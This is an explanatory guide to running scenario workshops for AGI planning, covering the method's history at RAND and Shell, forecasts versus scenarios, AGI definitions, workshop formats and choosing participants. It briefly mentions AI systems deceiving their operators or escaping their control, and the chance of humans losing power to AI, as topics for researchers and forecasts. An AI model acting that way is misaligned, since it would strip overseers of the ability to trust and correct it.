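# Planning for Artificial General Intelligence with Scenario Workshops

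## What scenario analysis is and why planners use it for artificial general intelligence

Scenario analysis, or scenario planning, is a method of preparing for the future without settling on a single prediction. Planners write several contrasting accounts of how events could unfold and then ask how their decisions would fare in each. Military strategists developed the method in the 1950s, the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell brought it into business around 1970, and governments and climate researchers now use it widely. The accounts often come from workshops, where people with different knowledge argue about what could happen and what would follow.

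Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs most cognitive or economically valuable work at or above human level. Experts disagree about when it will exist, and some doubt that present methods can produce it. Governments and companies still have to decide now how much to spend on safety testing or what to teach in schools, and the right choices depend on whether AGI comes and how fast.

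### Scenarios, forecasts and deep uncertainty

A scenario is a coherent account of one way the future could unfold, not a prediction. *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, is an AGI scenario that follows one path from the AI systems of that year to systems that automate AI research and so improve very quickly. A planning exercise usually has between two and seven scenarios, according to *Global-Change Scenarios*, the U.S. Climate Change Science Program's review of how different fields use the method. Each scenario has enough detail for knowledgeable people to find it realistic, but not so much that they lose sight of the large pattern. A small group of contrasting scenarios meant for use together is called a scenario set.

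A forecast is a statement of what will happen or when, usually with a probability. On Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, the median predicted date for AGI was about 2070 in 2020 and about 2033 in early 2026. Those figures come from *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the policy research organisation RAND that language models largely drafted and RAND staff checked.

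Events can show a forecast to be wrong, but a scenario fails by contradicting itself or teaching its users nothing. Kokotajlo moved his estimate for AGI from about 2027 to about 2030 within a year of publishing *AI 2027*. An official who had used the story to consider whether her agency could cope with automated AI research had no reason to discard her findings because of that change.

Deep uncertainty exists when people cannot agree on the probabilities, on how the system works, or on the full list of possible outcomes. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* also includes disagreement over how to value the outcomes. In AGI planning, one example is the question of what happens once AI systems can do most AI research. Some researchers expect a feedback loop that produces years of progress in months. Others expect shortages of hardware, data or theoretical insight to keep progress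 slow for a decade or more. Averaging their probabilities would hide their disagreement about how AI progress works.

### From RAND to Shell

In the 1940s and 1950s, analysts, mainly at RAND, adapted the military war game to study nuclear-age crises. They borrowed the word "scenario" from film and theatre, where it means a brief sketch of plot and character. Herman Kahn, a physicist and nuclear strategist at RAND, usually gets credit for turning scenarios into a method, which he took to the Hudson Institute when he co-founded it in 1961. Some lessons from these games were mundane. In a 1960s game about a Soviet invasion of Iran, one participant realised that the country held ten times as much usable jet fuel as planners had thought, because Iranian households cooked and heated with kerosene.

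The Hudson Institute's *The Use of Scenarios* gives several reasons for writing scenarios, two of which apply directly to AGI. Writing a scenario breaks the habit of projecting the present into a future that everyone agrees will be different. It also supplies artificial case histories where real ones are scarce. *The Use of Scenarios* acknowledges, however, that scenarios may be of little or no help with the possibilities they leave out.

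Shell turned to scenarios because it had lost confidence in its forecasts. The planning system it introduced in 1965 covered the whole chain from oil well to petrol station six years ahead and assumed that existing trends would continue. Longer-range studies inside the company then suggested that oil would switch from a buyers' to a sellers' market. Pierre Wack, who directed Shell's work on the business environment from 1971 to 1981, recalled in the Harvard Business Review article *Scenarios* (Wack, 1985) that the first company-wide set looked respectable but was no use to top management. It combined the obvious uncertainties, such as economic growth and the taxes that oil producers would charge, into four consistent futures. These managers routinely decided whether to risk $5 million or $50 million on exploration, but they had geological theories and comparable cases to help them judge where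 to drill. The scenarios presented uncertainties without a similar basis for judging them.

In September 1972 Shell's planners tried again with two families of scenarios. One centred on a disruption of oil supply and a steep rise in prices. The other was meant to show managers what they would have to believe to carry on as before. Its "three-miracles" scenario required large finds in every oil province at once, oil-producing countries happy to pump out their reserves for money they could not usefully spend, and no war or accident that would call for spare capacity. Top management paid attention, but no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres acted on the scenarios.

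Wack concluded from this that his team had been pursuing the wrong goal, because a good document about the future was of little use by itself. The team needed to change each manager's mental model, the set of assumptions within which he looked for options, and it designed the 1973 scenarios to do that. The oil embargo began in October of that year. Shell was ready for it, although its 1972 scenarios had placed the disruption in 1975.

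By Wack's own account, Shell's scenarios relied partly on prediction. Planners often cite this episode as proof that scenarios work without it, and Harvard Business Review (2013) said that Shell-style planning was never really about predicting the future. But by 1973 Wack's team regarded a sharp rise in oil prices as certain and told managers so, leaving open only when it would come and how far it would go. They had compared each producing country's reserves with its ability to spend the revenue. People who plan for AGI have far fewer facts of that kind. Wack was also judging his own work, and he admits that the embargo itself convinced the managers whom the scenarios had not. Schoemaker and Phadnis (2026), in *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick*, add that Shell's later scenarios were perhaps less farsighted but had a far deeper impact, because senior leaders owned them. To establish the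 method, Shell also had to train people and redesign its planning system.

### Why AGI is a hard subject

AGI has no precedent, so nobody has a record of predicting its arrival correctly. Forecasters can do well on short, well-specified questions, but this does not show that they can predict when a one-time event will happen if its definition is disputed.

Definitions of AGI differ widely. OpenAI's charter defines it as systems that do most economically valuable work. A stricter definition requires AI to match the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a test based on ten domains of human cognition, on which GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. AI counts as "transformative" if it changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, whatever its abilities. A system could meet one of these definitions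 years before it meets another, or never meet the other at all. The choice of definition therefore affects when people expect AGI, and it also affects what they recommend. In RAND exercises in 2024, participants' recommendations varied dramatically with the definition of AGI they had in mind and the lead time they thought they had.

Experts who share a definition of AGI still disagree about how it would develop and spread. Sarma and colleagues trace most of the dispute to three questions: whether larger versions of present systems will be enough or AGI needs new ideas; how fast capable AI would spread through an economy that has regulators, liability law and factories to rebuild; and how quickly AI would go on improving once it reached human level. Any combination of answers is possible. Someone who expects AGI within five years but little effect on employment for twenty needs a different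 plan from someone who expects AGI and large effects on employment at the same time.

For this reason Sarma and colleagues separate three stages that talk of "AGI arriving" runs together:

- **Capability existence:** a system with the ability exists for the first time, probably inside the company that built it.
- **Operational deployment:** organisations have built the ability into widely used products and workflows.
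- **Onset of societal transformation:** the effects on productivity, jobs, national security or geopolitics become measurable at a significant scale.

The gaps between stages can be long. American factories adopted electric power two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector. The gaps may be much shorter for software, since ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, and a capable enough AI might help with its own deployment. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may therefore both be right. A planner has to know which stage a decision depends on. A model that can help design a pathogen is a security problem from the day it exists, whereas retraining can begin once signs appear in the labour market, provided somebody has already set up the programme.

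In the best-known survey of AI researchers, forecasts depended heavily on how the question was framed. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023. They asked some when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines would do so in every occupation, which they called full automation of labour. The combined answers, usually quoted as medians, gave a 50% chance of the first by 2047 and of the second only by 2116.

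Both survey questions told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, so the 69-year gap between the two dates can't simply be read as the time AI would need to spread through the economy, although Sarma and colleagues do describe the later date as one that requires economic deployment. Occupations consist largely of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. Grace and colleagues suspect an effect of framing, though they do not know the cause. Respondents considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, before they dated the automation of all jobs, and some may have had adoption in mind despite the instruction. A smaller change of wording also affected the answers. Researchers who gave probabilities for fixed years put the 50% point for "every task" 34 years away, while those who gave years for fixed probabilities put it 17 years away. A plan based on one date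 from such a survey therefore depends partly on how the questions were asked.

The answers have also aged quickly. The same researchers expected AI to take 27 years, until about 2050, to solve a long-standing open mathematics problem of the Millennium Prize kind. AI's results in mathematics have since improved much faster than that date would suggest. In their review, which runs to February 2026, Sarma and colleagues still placed the leading models well below expert level on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. By September models had reached 94% on it, as the writer Benjamin Todd noted in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). The strongest models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Scenarios written in 2023, such as those from the UK Government Office for Science, started from a picture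 of AI that is now out of date.

### Several futures or one set of odds

The main argument for scenarios is that planners can prepare for a contingency without agreeing on its probability. Defence ministries already plan in detail for a war over Taiwan, even if they think it unlikely, because it is plausible, would matter enormously, and would leave no time to plan once it began. Sarma and colleagues want governments to treat early AGI the same way. RAND makes the general case against "predict-then-act" methods, in which experts must agree on the future before anyone can choose a policy. It recommends looking for a robust option, one that does acceptably well in every scenario considered. A government team able to test advanced AI systems is a fair candidate, since it would be useful whether AGI came in 2030 or 2050. Lempert (2025) goes further in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and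 the Great Acceleration*, arguing that under deep uncertainty predictions can undermine trust and get in the way of good decisions.

Shell's planners addressed uncertain timing by adding two "phantom" scenarios to their main ones of 1973. In these, the oil shock came 5 or 15 years late. The planners used them to measure what Shell would regret if it prepared for a shock that came late. AGI planners can do the same with scenarios in which AGI arrives late, to learn which preparations are cheap to maintain and which become ruinous.

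Forecasters object that money and staff are limited, so planners must rank contingencies, which requires judging how likely each one is. Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman point out in *Integrated Strategic Forecasting* that a set of scenarios does not supply that judgement. The U.S. Climate Change Science Program observes that any serious use of a scenario presumes some minimum likelihood, because otherwise nobody would spend time on it. A planner who claims to avoid probabilities has therefore used an unstated one to choose the scenarios. Sarma and colleagues also warn that if a small chance of catastrophe is reason enough to act, it can justify almost any level of precautionary spending.

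Suppose that a preparation costs C and would prevent a loss of L if an event occurred. It is worth making if the probability of the event is greater than C/L. If the cost is 1 and the loss is 50, the threshold is 2%, so two advisers who put the chance of AGI by 2032 at 10% and 70% should both support the preparation. If the cost is 20, the threshold rises to 40%, and only the second adviser should support it. The scenario planner's argument therefore holds for preparations that cost little relative to the loss they would prevent, because these require very little agreement about probability. The forecaster's objection still applies to expensive or irreversible measures, such as a halt to some kinds of AI development, which require much more agreement.

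Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, and the national security writer Peter Scoblic recommend that planners use both scenarios and forecasts. Tetlock and Scoblic (2021) describe scenario planners as believing that there are too many possible futures to judge anything beyond plausibility, and forecasters as believing that the odds can be calculated. Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman propose combining the methods by writing the scenarios first, breaking each into the developments that would lead to it, and asking forecasters for probabilities on narrow questions about those developments that will be resolved soon. For AGI, one such question might be whether an AI system will complete a software project of several weeks on its own by a given date. Forecasters are good at questions like this, and they don't have to predict when AGI itself will arrive. The answers also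 give planners early evidence of which scenario they are in. Planners can tie that evidence to triggers, which are observable events agreed in advance that start a review or a prepared action.

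## Setting the purpose, the question and the format

Before inviting anyone, an organiser has to decide what the exercise is for, what question it will address, what will count as AGI and how far ahead to look. The format comes after that, even if someone already wants a war game, because people always use foresight for someone and for some purpose, as the OECD's public-sector innovation observatory, OPSI, points out.

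### Purpose

Most AGI exercises have one of four purposes. They can show a department where its draft plan would fail, help a group pin down what its members disagree about on AGI, give a crisis team practice at deciding quickly on poor information, or help a government plan a route to the kind of future it wants.

These purposes need very different amounts of work. *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), a UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science) manual for officials, estimates that a team of 4 to 16 people can test a policy against ready-made scenarios in one full day. If the team has to build the scenarios first, the work takes several weeks.

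Finding the source of a disagreement can take longer still. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an exercise from April and May 2023 with 11 sceptics and 11 people who were concerned about AI. The two groups disagreed strongly about the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. They spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing, and the median sceptic put in 80 hours. A one-day workshop can at best suggest where a group's disagreement might come from.

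Organisers often want a workshop to serve two purposes, but some purposes conflict. For example, participants have to accept the scenario and act within it when they are rehearsing a crisis, but they have to challenge it if the aim is to expose a disagreement. An organiser who wants both should plan separate sessions and tell participants which one they are in.

### The focal question

The focal question is the decision or problem that the exercise is meant to inform. GO-Science calls it the scoping question and advises organisers to frame every session with it. It warns against making the question too narrow, since people studying the future of the car would miss changes that they would catch by studying mobility. With AGI, the usual mistake is to make the question too broad. "What will AGI do to us?" covers employment, war and human extinction, and no group could tell when it had answered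 it.

The organiser makes the question usable by asking who will act on the answer, what their options are, and when they must decide. Suppose the client is an education ministry that is considering a large programme to train office workers and must decide in its autumn 2027 budget. The question becomes: "Should the ministry commit in autumn 2027 to ten years of this training, or pay for it two years at a time?"

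The question no longer mentions AGI. The scenarios cover it instead, by varying how much office work AI can do and how quickly employers let it do that work. "How should the ministry respond when AGI arrives in 2030?" also has a decision-maker and a date, but it assumes an arrival date for AGI, which is the most disputed point, and gives the ministry no options to choose between. Organizers can test a question by imagining two opposite answers to it. If the ministry would do the same thing after either answer, the question needs more work.

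Teams that borrow scenarios still have to do this task. GO-Science made the five scenarios in *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) broad so that every department could use them. Policy teams still have to work out what each scenario would mean for their own area.

### A definition that people can check

The previous section described how much people's recommendations depend on their definition of AGI. An organiser can limit the problem by writing the definition as a list of things that a system can be seen to do. GO-Science does this with three levels of AI capability in 2030:

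- AI outperforms humans at a minority of cognitive tasks.
- AI matches most humans at most cognitive tasks and outperforms them in certain domains.
- AI outperforms expert humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

Nobody has to agree on which level counts as AGI. The scenario narratives make the levels more concrete. At the middle level, for example, AI can automate most tasks a remote human worker could do.

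A workshop about one decision can use a more exact definition. The education ministry might define AGI as a system that receives the same instructions and software as a remote employee, completes nine in ten month-long office projects to a standard the manager accepts, and costs less than the employee. Each of these conditions settles a point that participants might otherwise argue about. The success rate matters especially, because impressive figures are often based on a low success rate. GO-Science cites measurements by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, of the longest software tasks that leading models complete about half the time. That length rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. It would be shorter for an employer who needs work done correctly nine times in ten.

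The same measurements show a 180-fold increase in less than two years, so a definition can quickly become outdated. GO-Science set even the lowest point on its capability scale well above the systems of mid-2026, so that no scenario was already out of date. An organiser who reuses older scenarios should check their lowest level against current models shortly before the workshop.

### The horizon and the client's own policies

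The horizon is the year in which the scenarios end. GO-Science recommends a horizon of at least 5 years, and generally 10 to 20. Its 2026 AI scenarios depart from this advice by stopping at 2030, with only a few points about developments towards 2040. GO-Science judges that outcomes become significantly more uncertain over the longer period.

How long the decision will bind the client is a better guide to the horizon than either figure. A two-year contract for AI software needs a short horizon. A school curriculum that changes in 2028 will still shape pupils who leave in 2040, so scenarios ending in 2030 would miss most of its effects, even if the later years are uncertain.

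The organiser also has to decide whether the scenarios include the client's own future actions. GO-Science's earlier set, *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), is "policy off", meaning it contains no new UK government policy to shape AI. Officials can then add a proposed policy to each scenario and ask what would change. If a scenario already included a successful licensing scheme, officials couldn't use it to test whether licensing works, because the writers would have assumed that it does.

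This choice made the earlier scenarios gloomy. Most of the experts GO-Science consulted thought that good outcomes would require government action, so the office deliberately left out any largely benign future. The 2026 set also leaves out UK policy, but it adds a more hopeful scenario, Augmented Growth, for balance. In that scenario, allied countries agree on shared safety standards. It is hard to imagine the UK having no part in this, so the scenario does not entirely separate the world from the client's policy.

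Leaving the client out of a scenario is easier for Britain than for the US government or a leading AI company, whose decisions drive many of the events in any AGI scenario. Those clients can instead assume that their present policies continue, write that assumption down, and test changes to those policies.

### Comparing the formats

Five formats cover most of what organisers use. The table gives typical figures; those for scenario sets and backcasting come from GO-Science.

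| Format | Suits | Preparation | Length | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario set | Testing a plan against several futures | A list of at least ten critical uncertainties | A workshop of 4–5 hours or more; several weeks with research and policy testing | A few contrasting narratives |
| One detailed path | Working out what a single expectation implies | Research by the writers | From a few days to many months | One dated story |
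| Individual scenario writing | Clarifying views and finding disagreements | A template with stages and prompts | From about two hours to a day | One scenario per participant |
| Backcasting | Finding a route to a wanted future | A future that participants accept as a goal | 4–5 hours over two workshops; 90 minutes for a quick version | A timeline back to the present and an action plan |
| Tabletop exercise | Rehearsing a crisis | Roles, an opening situation and rules for adjudication | From a few hours to a day | A record of decisions and of the gaps they exposed |

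A set of scenarios tests a plan against several futures, but each story stays fairly short. A single scenario, such as *AI 2027*, has room for a long chain of causes, and the writer has to work out how each event leads to the next. This exercise can be useful even when it takes only a few days. For *A 2032 Takeoff Story*, romeo (2025) spent three Sundays writing down the future he thought most likely. He calls the endings weak, and he no longer fully endorses some details, because writing them made him look into the subject and slightly change his views. But a ministry that tested its plan only against his story would not learn how the plan might fare in other futures.

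For clients who want numbers, an organiser can combine a scenario set with forecasts. *AI risk and policy forecasts from Metaculus and FLI* reports on a workshop that did this. FLI is the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology. The workshop's four scenarios differed in how fast AI improved and in whether laboratories and countries cooperated. Experts named and ranked the developments that would push the world towards each scenario. For the twenty or so most important developments, the organisers identified possible government policies and joint actions by AI laboratories, and wrote forecasting questions.

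### Writing scenarios alone and revising them in threes

*Scenario forecasting workshop materials and learnings* reports on a workshop in which each participant wrote a scenario describing, in five stages, what would happen between the present and artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at every cognitive task. The scenarios therefore ended with an event, which each writer could place in a different year. Participants then reviewed, discussed and revised the scenarios in groups of three. A final session allowed free discussion, more revision and feedback.

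The organisers had participants write scenarios for several reasons. A writer may find that an abstract view is hard to turn into events, that two of her views conflict, or that a side issue matters more than she thought. A written scenario also shows others what she means by a term such as "AGI", and readers can later compare it with what happened.

Conditional forecasts guided the group discussions. Each reader assumed that a colleague's scenario had come true up to a certain stage, then gave a new median date for superintelligence. The organisers asked similar questions about the chance that humans would lose power to AI and the chance of a good future. A large change in a reader's date after stage two shows that she considers the events in that stage strong evidence. If her date hardly changes but the scenario's writer considers stage two decisive, the two have a disagreement to discuss.

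Such answers also show why a detailed scenario can be informative even if it is improbable. Suppose a reader gives superintelligence by 2035 a 30% chance, gives the first two stages of her colleague's scenario a 20% chance, and would double her estimate to 60% if she saw them happen. To be consistent, she must lower her estimate by only a quarter, to 22.5%, if they do not happen, because 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 22.5% = 30%.

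Nearly all of the 23 people who answered the feedback survey said the workshop had been a good use of their time. They generally found the writing more valuable than the discussion, and the organisers thought a workshop with a much larger share of writing might be better. One organiser was less enthusiastic and considered the event valuable mostly because it made people do something they had already wanted to do. In late 2024, the organisers ran a simplified version at a conference called The Curve, where participants had 75 minutes to write, divided between the run-up to AGI and what came after.

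Romeo Dean and a colleague also adapted the format for AISST, a student AI safety group at Harvard. The students read and discussed for two hours, then spent four hours alternating between silent writing and small-group discussion. Dean and his colleague dropped the conditional forecasts about superintelligence and doom, and thought the format was better without them. They also added forecasts for seven AI benchmarks, but that was too many for the time, and in hindsight they would have used about three.

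This evidence is thin because it consists of the organisers' impressions and the ratings of people who had chosen to come. It does support giving the writing more time when participants want to clarify their own thinking. It is much weaker support for doing so in an exercise meant to expose disagreement for a client, where the client may need the discussion even if the participants enjoy it less.

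### Working back from 2045

In backcasting, participants start from a future they want and work out how the world got there. On 12 June 2024, at RAND's Washington office, RAND and the Long Run Institute tried a version that added history. Lempert, Welburn and colleagues (2025) explain in *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* that AI might change society so much that participants would struggle to imagine the result. History could ground their speculation in what had happened before, and it could make great change easier to believe in, since the present already differs so much from the past.

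The 12 participants included business leaders, financiers, technologists, officials and two former members of Congress, one from each party. They split into two groups, each with its own scenario of human flourishing in 2045. In Rising Choir, a public AI tool lets billions of people take part in decisions, and robots have helped expand the world economy twentyfold. In The Singularis, people with AI implants live in harmony with people without them. The workshop set existential risk from AGI aside, and in Rising Choir AI has explicitly not become AGI. The case therefore provides evidence about the workshop method but little about AGI itself.

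In the morning, the groups imagined they had written a best-selling book of 2045 explaining how this happy future had come about. After an hour, a journalist who covers AI interviewed their spokespeople as if they were on a book tour. Over lunch, staff of the Long Run Institute presented three historical cases: machines that displaced workers, the investment booms and crashes around technologies such as electricity, and the monopolies of the late 19th and early 20th centuries. The groups then spent another hour revising their routes to this future.

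The Rising Choir group spent much of the morning doubting its scenario, including the idea that a decentralised public tool would value expert information. After lunch it discussed how societies might rebuild institutions designed for the 20th century, and cited historical cases of people managing complicated affairs without state direction. The Singularis group had already sketched a route to its scenario in the morning, in which patients demand AI implants for chronic illness, regulators approve them, and the treatments grow into enhancements. Later it discussed regulation, investment and how few sources of technical advice governments have outside the large technology companies.

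History appeared to play an important part in this shift, according to Lempert and colleagues. It may have, but the afternoon was also each group's second attempt at the same task, after an hour of practice and an interview. People often raise their objections first and become more constructive later. The workshop had no formal evaluation that could separate these explanations. For future exercises, the organisers suggest surveying participants before and after, and comparing workshops with and without the history.

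Participants wanted regulation that could adapt faster, new approaches to AI monopolies and more international cooperation, but these were broad themes without dated steps. The timetable, which left 45 minutes for near-term policy, helps explain why. GO-Science devotes more of a backcasting exercise to near-term policy. Its participants place the necessary events on a timeline, mark which ones they control fully, partly or not at all, and work out how to bring about or influence each. Lempert and colleagues also recommend letting participants write their own scenarios, which might extend the workshop from one day to two.

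### When purpose and format do not match

Backcasting works most easily with people who already want the future in question. In an earlier RAND study on ending road deaths, the participants had committed themselves to that goal before they arrived. In Washington the organisers had to supply the future, and the Rising Choir group spent its first hour asking whether it was possible, which was a reasonable question but one for a different exercise.

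Other mismatches appear only in the results. Suppose an organiser runs a crisis game and reports that AGI is likely to arrive in about four years. Each turn in the game stands for a year, and a facilitator rolls dice that give AGI a one-in-four chance of arriving each turn. The average wait is therefore 1 divided by ¼, or four turns. Repeating the game a hundred times would make the average more precise but add no knowledge about AI, because the date came from the rules. An organiser can spot this mismatch by checking whether the main finding was already in the facilitator's instructions.

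Surveys are a more natural source of dates. But Avin (2024) cautions in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* that they show what people believe and not why, and that readers should not treat the answers as calibrated predictions. A crisis game can show whether officials with six months' warning know whom to call and what they have the power to order. An organiser who cares about timing can take an early and a late date from forecasters, run the game once with each, and see which decisions change.

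A scenario set will also disappoint a client who wanted probabilities. GO-Science avoids this misunderstanding by stating that its scenarios do not cover likelihoods.

An organiser can catch most of these problems with little effort by drafting the final page of results, with invented findings, before choosing a format. If the invented finding is "the ministry should pay for training two years at a time, because the ten-year contract fails in three of five futures", the organiser needs a set of scenarios and a plan to test. If it is "nobody knew who could order the model to be taken offline", the organiser needs a tabletop exercise.

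## Choosing who attends

The focal question largely determines whom to invite. Most AGI exercises start with technologists who build and deploy AI systems, researchers who study AGI and its safety, and policymakers. Each group knows things the others can't easily look up, and each has something to gain or defend.

### Technologists, AGI researchers and policymakers

Technologists know which tasks AI fails at in real work, what it costs to run and, often, what their company will release next. They may know much less about why a hospital or a tax office takes years to change a procedure. Their employers also want customers, investors and rules they can accept. According to the OECD (2024) summary of the June 2024 meeting of its Expert Group on AI Futures, one participant complained that big technology companies often drive the discussion of AGI to help them raise money.

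The same group later saw that a company's contribution can be useful but partial. In March 2025 Anthropic's head of product public policy showed members how Claude 3.7 Sonnet could help congressional staff analyse bills, write recommendations and draft emails (OECD, 2025). Members learned what a current product could do, but on a task the company had chosen. Some of them raised the problem of errors that build up over a long job, which is worth raising about any demonstration. A system that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish a 20-step task without a mistake only about 36% of the time, if the mistakes are independent and nobody corrects them.

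AGI and safety researchers know how to measure AI capabilities, what might speed up or block further progress, and how a system could deceive its operators or escape their control. They are also more willing than most people to think hard about an unprecedented future. But they tend to assume that what AI can do determines what will happen. They have interests too, since they depend on grants and some have staked their reputations on published predictions.

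Scenarios that drew only on this expertise might resemble a draft that the OECD group discussed in March 2025. The draft had four levels of AI capability, from a plateau to a "transformative advance". Several members objected that two futures with equally capable AI could differ greatly in how widely people used it, who controlled it and how governments regulated it. Others doubted that anyone could draw policy lessons without that context. Researchers alone may be enough for a technical question, such as the one behind the AGI roadmap workshop of 2009, but a workshop on a government's question should include other people too.

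Policymakers know what powers a government has, how long a law takes to pass and which similar schemes have failed, but they tend to plan for the AI they have already seen. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026), several speakers at a forum in the US Capitol thought the American government's efforts were fragmented and mostly aimed at today's applications. Officials also have departments to protect, so they may prefer scenarios in which their own department needs more staff or somebody else is responsible for the problem.

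### Economists, security officials, workers and the public

Economists are useful because AI could become able to do a job without the worker losing it. In its first AI scenarios, GO-Science treated job losses as part of the uncertainty about how widely people would use AI. After peer review, it made labour displacement a separate uncertainty in the 2026 set, because widespread AI use could either replace workers or make them more productive. GO-Science thanked 29 external experts in the first report, one of whom had a title identifying him as an economist. The 16 it thanked in 2026 included at least two economists, Anton Korinek and Diane Coyle. This doesn't prove that economists brought about the change, but they would insist on this kind of distinction.

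Security officials think about people who would use AI to do harm. In *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's survey of American national security practitioners, 72% put misuse by adversaries among their top three threats. But the Washington think tank CNAS (2026) finds that people concerned with AI and national security have paid limited attention to how AI companies make money, although this affects which systems the companies build and who gets them.

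A group without workers will still discuss jobs, but may treat job losses as somebody else's problem. In Ottawa on 26 March 2025, the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, and the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister, ran a one-day workshop on AI and national security. According to *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, the roughly 30 participants included security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives. In the scenario where AI progress stalls but adoption continues, participants treated job losses mainly as a cause of unrest that could threaten domestic security. This was reasonable in a security workshop, and other discussions that day did call for income support. A trade union official would probably also have asked whether employers must consult their staff before automating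 a job. Charities and civil rights groups can raise similar questions about people harmed by automated decisions. Unions and campaign groups are not neutral either, because a union answers to its members, who already have jobs, and a campaign group answers to its donors.

Members of the public can tell officials which futures they would accept, and why. GO-Science commissioned the research company Thinks to find this out for its first scenarios. Thinks recruited 32 people in three locations, with varied backgrounds and opinions about AI, and each attended two workshops. The first was in person. Participants discussed the importance of safety, capability, use and constraints, explored all five scenarios and then reconsidered their priorities. In the second, held online, they reviewed the researchers' analysis of the first workshop and discussed who should act on the risks.

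The participants put safety first and saw job losses as inevitable. They wanted the government to stop companies from making staff redundant, and to retrain and support people who lost their jobs to AI. Their favourite scenario was AI Disappoints, in which progress is slower than many expected and investors put their money elsewhere. A finance ministry might regard that future as a failure, so it would benefit from knowing that voters might be relieved.

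However, the preference partly reflected the choices on offer, since none of the five scenarios was benign and AI Disappoints avoided the main dangers of the other four. GO-Science also acknowledges that it ran the engagement faster and on a smaller scale than it would have liked. Small groups are common in this kind of work. For example, ai@cam's *AI Public Dialogues* brought together 40 people in Liverpool and Cambridge in September 2024 to discuss AI in public services. Groups of this size are useful for learning what reasons people give, but are too small to show how many people in the country share them.

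Unlike most of the other guests, people from outside the US and Europe tend to live under governments with little power over the companies that build the leading systems. According to a United Nations advisory body cited in Emerj's *Business Implications of Global AGI Regulation and Oversight*, 118 countries have no meaningful role in AI governance. Some of these countries could lose a large export industry if foreign companies stopped outsourcing office work, and American and European participants could easily overlook this risk.

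### Filling a selection grid

Nobody can invite every group to every workshop, so the organiser needs a way to choose. One method is to list the knowledge that the focal question requires, the authority to act on the answer, and the people exposed to the consequences. Suppose a government asks: "Which support for office workers should we put in the autumn 2027 budget, in case AI takes over much of their work by 2030?" The lists might read:

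- **Knowledge:** what AI will be able to do and how reliably; how fast firms will adopt it; what will happen to jobs and pay; how benefits and retraining work in practice.
- **Authority:** the budget; benefit rules and redundancy law; firms' decisions to hire and fire; the protection of essential services.
- **Exposure:** people in office jobs; people about to look for one; households that could not pay their bills without an office wage; people abroad who do outsourced office work.

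The organiser then draws a grid with a row for each guest and a column for each list, and adds names until no column is empty and every item on the lists has at least one name against it. With 16 places, the result could look like this:

| Guest | Knowledge | Authority | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer at a leading AI company | What AI will do next | | |
| Tester at a government AI institute | How reliable AI is | | |
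| AGI researcher who expects slow progress | What could hold AI back | | |
| Labour economist | Jobs and pay | | |
| Operations director of a large insurer | Adoption in big firms | Hiring and firing | |
| Owner of a small accountancy firm | Adoption in small firms | Hiring and firing | Could lose clients to AI |
| Finance ministry official | Tax revenue | Budget | |
| Employment ministry official | Benefit law | Benefit rules and redundancy law | |
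| Security official | Dependence on a few AI suppliers | Essential services | |
| Job centre manager | How long a new payment takes to set up | | Staff would face the queues |
| Head of an adult education college | Which retraining works | Course places | |
| Trade union official | Disputes over automation | Collective bargaining | Represents office workers |
| Insurance claims handler | What the job involves | | Has an office job |
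| Recent graduate | Entry-level recruitment | | Wants an office job |
| Debt adviser from a charity | How households cope without a wage | | Represents people in debt |
| Manager of a call centre in Manila | Foreign clients' plans | Hiring in Manila | Staff do outsourced work |

A ministry would probably first suggest guests like those in the top nine rows. Those nine cover every item on the authority list, but none of them has, or is looking for, an office job that AI might take. Inviting the people in the lower rows loses little expertise, because a job centre manager knows things about paying benefits that a ministry may not.

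The grid doesn't show whether all the guests hold the same view of AI. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) distinguishes three common views: that present AI is overhyped, that it is a powerful but normal technology like electricity, and that it could lead to autonomous systems beyond human control. Its analysis relies largely on the last two. An organiser can ask each guest beforehand which view is closest to theirs and replace someone if all the answers match. In the example, the engineer and the sceptical AGI researcher each fill only one cell, but the workshop needs both because they disagree about speed.

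The person invited for their authority doesn't have to be the most senior. The official who drafts a minister's advice is often a better guest than the minister, who can rarely spare a day and may not want to speculate in front of strangers. The claims handler and the graduate may lose a day's pay to sit among specialists who use unfamiliar terms, so the organiser should pay them and brief them in advance. Inviting two such people also makes it easier for each to speak.

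Who should attend depends on the question. If the government wanted to know how to stop people from stealing an AI model, the organisers could invite people who run data centres instead of the graduate and the debt adviser.

### How real exercises recruited

The OECD announced its expert group in July 2023, and by June 2024 it had more than 65 members. Its co-chairs came from the three groups that most organisers start with: Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley; Francesca Rossi of IBM; and Michael Schönstein of the German government. One member still worried about the wider consultation and proposed surveying experts in universities and civil society, because governments already consult the private sector regularly.

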